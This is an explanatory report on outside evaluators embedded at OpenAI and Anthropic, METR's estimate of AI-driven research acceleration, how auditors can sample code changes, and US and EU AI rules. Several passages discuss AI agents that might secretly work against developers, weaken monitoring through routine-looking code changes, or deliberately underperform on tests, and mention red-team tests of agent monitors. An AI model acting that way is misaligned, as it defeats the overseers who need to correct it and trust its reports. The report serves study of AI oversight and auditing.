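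Apollo has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

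Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, and objected that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

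Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Two other terms partly offset these limits. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

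Under the principles it set out in September, OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication while it fixes problems, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay keeps the details from attackers until there is a fix, as with serious flaws in curl. But a long delay could leave the public relying on safeguards that the company knows are weak.

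### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

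METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

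Even with access to the company's data, METR could give only a broad range for the acceleration in progress. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of that acceleration. If the current rate is twice the old one, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of progress in algorithms, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence. This is better than relying on Anthropic's assurance, but the public still can't inspect the evidence itself.

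The UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

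METR criticised Anthropic despite its access. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

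METR had also read a private version of that risk report, which was less certain than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which only someone with access to both versions could have pointed out.

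METR ran two shorter exercises, each lasting three weeks, to test the systems that monitor internal AI agents. It tested Anthropic's systems first, then worked with Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, to test OpenAI's. METR reports new vulnerabilities from both exercises. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

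### How much a small team can check

The volume of code at these companies is far beyond what a few evaluators could read. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, although a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. At 25,000 changes a day, the number Meta's RADAR system reviews, the other 12 per cent would be about 3,000.

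The 88 per cent figure measures how involved people are in the work, not how much of it they inspect. An engineer who writes a request and accepts whatever comes back has steered the change without checking it. The engineer is also an employee, so an outside auditor would still have to find out whether the checks took place.

The available evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI covers different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research and development that AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents, but not the share of code changes that need a person. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. At OpenAI, Codex wrote all the code for a million-line product while engineers set the goals,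 but that team may not be typical of the company.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came to roughly 1,100 working hours. At 200 lines an hour, that would be enough time to read about 5,500 changes of 40 lines each, less than a quarter of what RADAR reviews in a day. An auditor therefore has to use a sample to draw conclusions about all the changes.

Suppose an auditor reads 300 changes chosen at random and finds no serious fault. Let p be the true share of changes with one. The chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

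(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If the auditor drew the sample from 25,000 changes, there could still be about 250 faulty ones among them. There may also be none, since this is an upper limit and not an estimate. A larger sample lowers the limit, but only in proportion to the reading:

| Changes read without finding a fault | Upper bound on the share with faults | Faulty changes there could be in 25,000 | Reading time |
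|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 250 | 60 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 75 | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 | 600 hours |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who catches only 30 per cent of them has in effect checked 90 changes instead of 300. The upper bound rises to 3/90, or 3.3 per cent, and there could be more than 800 faulty changes.

Random sampling can show how common ordinary mistakes are, but it easily misses rare ones, as with Anthropic's test transcripts. If 10 of the 25,000 changes have a serious fault, a random sample of 300 has only about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a risk score puts six of the ten in the riskiest tenth of changes, as in Adams and colleagues' example from Meta, and the auditor draws all 300 at random from that tenth, the chance rises to 54 per cent.

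Someone hiding a fault can make the change look routine so that it gets a low risk score. The auditor can instead start from the harm the fault might do. If the worry is that an agent has weakened the company's monitoring, the auditor can list every change to the monitors, their permissions and their logs. That might leave 200 changes out of 25,000, few enough to read in full. A random sample of 300 changes would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of including a single hidden fault. A targeted search also lets the auditor follow up a clue, for example by looking at everything else the same agent did that day.

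A targeted search that finds nothing is evidence only about the places the auditor searched. Auditors therefore need some random sampling too, partly to discover kinds of fault nobody thought to look for. Both methods depend on complete records, which Anthropic's first search for break-ins lacked.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to set rules for AI developers, but the kind of inspection depends on whether a rule requires developers to publish a safety plan, let people oversee a system, or admit an outside auditor.

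California and New York mainly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises both laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company can report only the incidents it notices. If the 72 hours start when the company discovers an incident, Anthropic might still have taken months to report the false tip to the Philadelphia police under such a rule.

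Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

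A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, but a loan-approval system it helped write could be. Article 14 would then require that the bank's staff be able to question and override the system's decisions, but not that anyone read the code. A clerk who can reject any single loan decision might still have no way to notice that an agent had entered the wrong threshold for all of them.

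In September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. OpenAI says its four agreements are part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

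| Rule | Duty to disclose | Duty to allow human oversight | Duty to undergo an outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | No | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| White House accord | No | No | Voluntary, with auditors in place by 31 December 2026 |

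### Whether there are enough auditors

Outside audits may require relatively few people. If each of the six companies in the accord needed ten assessments a year, each as long as METR's 11-week study and staffed by two and a half people, the work would total 1,650 person-weeks, or about 34 full-time auditors. Money is also available, since METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

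People who are both qualified and independent are hard to find. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong but hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it. People usually gain that understanding by working at an AI company or closely with one. During METR's assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR is the only evaluator with teams at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fault it tends to miss could go unnoticed at both.

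Critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would generally treat having lived with or dated the people one audits as a conflict of interest. A bank cannot remove the supervisors that regulators place inside it, which limits Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

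METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its published criticism is evidence against the idea that it simply protects the company. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

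### The case for and against compulsory audits

A legal duty to undergo outside audits would address the problem of authority, because a company could no longer cancel a check that had become inconvenient. The duty would also cover companies that never volunteered. The law could let a regulator read the full report in confidence, so that protecting trade secrets would no longer mean showing the evidence only to the company and its auditor. Byrne has asked Anthropic to allow something close to this.

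Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems, as when Anthropic came across its missing transcripts while gathering records for METR. A company that expects an annual audit has a reason to keep such records in order.

The main argument against making audits compulsory is that nobody has agreed on what an auditor should test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A law passed too early could make a weak test the official standard, and a company could then cite a pass as proof of safety. This worry is serious because, in auditing games, experts at the UK AI Security Institute did no better than chance at identifying models that were deliberately underperforming.

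Adding auditors also gives more people access to AI companies' secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds data from several AI companies is an attractive target.

Annual audits are also infrequent compared with new models. If Google kept up its autumn pace of one new model every 12 days, about 30 would appear between one audit and the next.

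Cotra's objection and the problem of timing apply much less to audits of a company's procedures. An auditor can check whether the monitors cover every internal agent, plant a forbidden action to see whether it triggers an alert, and find out how long staff take to respond. None of this requires a settled theory of how AI systems might escape control, and the results don't become outdated with each release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. An auditor can already test a claim such as "Our monitors read every action that our agents take," whereas "Our model is safe" is too vague to test. Even the narrower claim that a model has no hidden objective would be hard to confirm with present methods.
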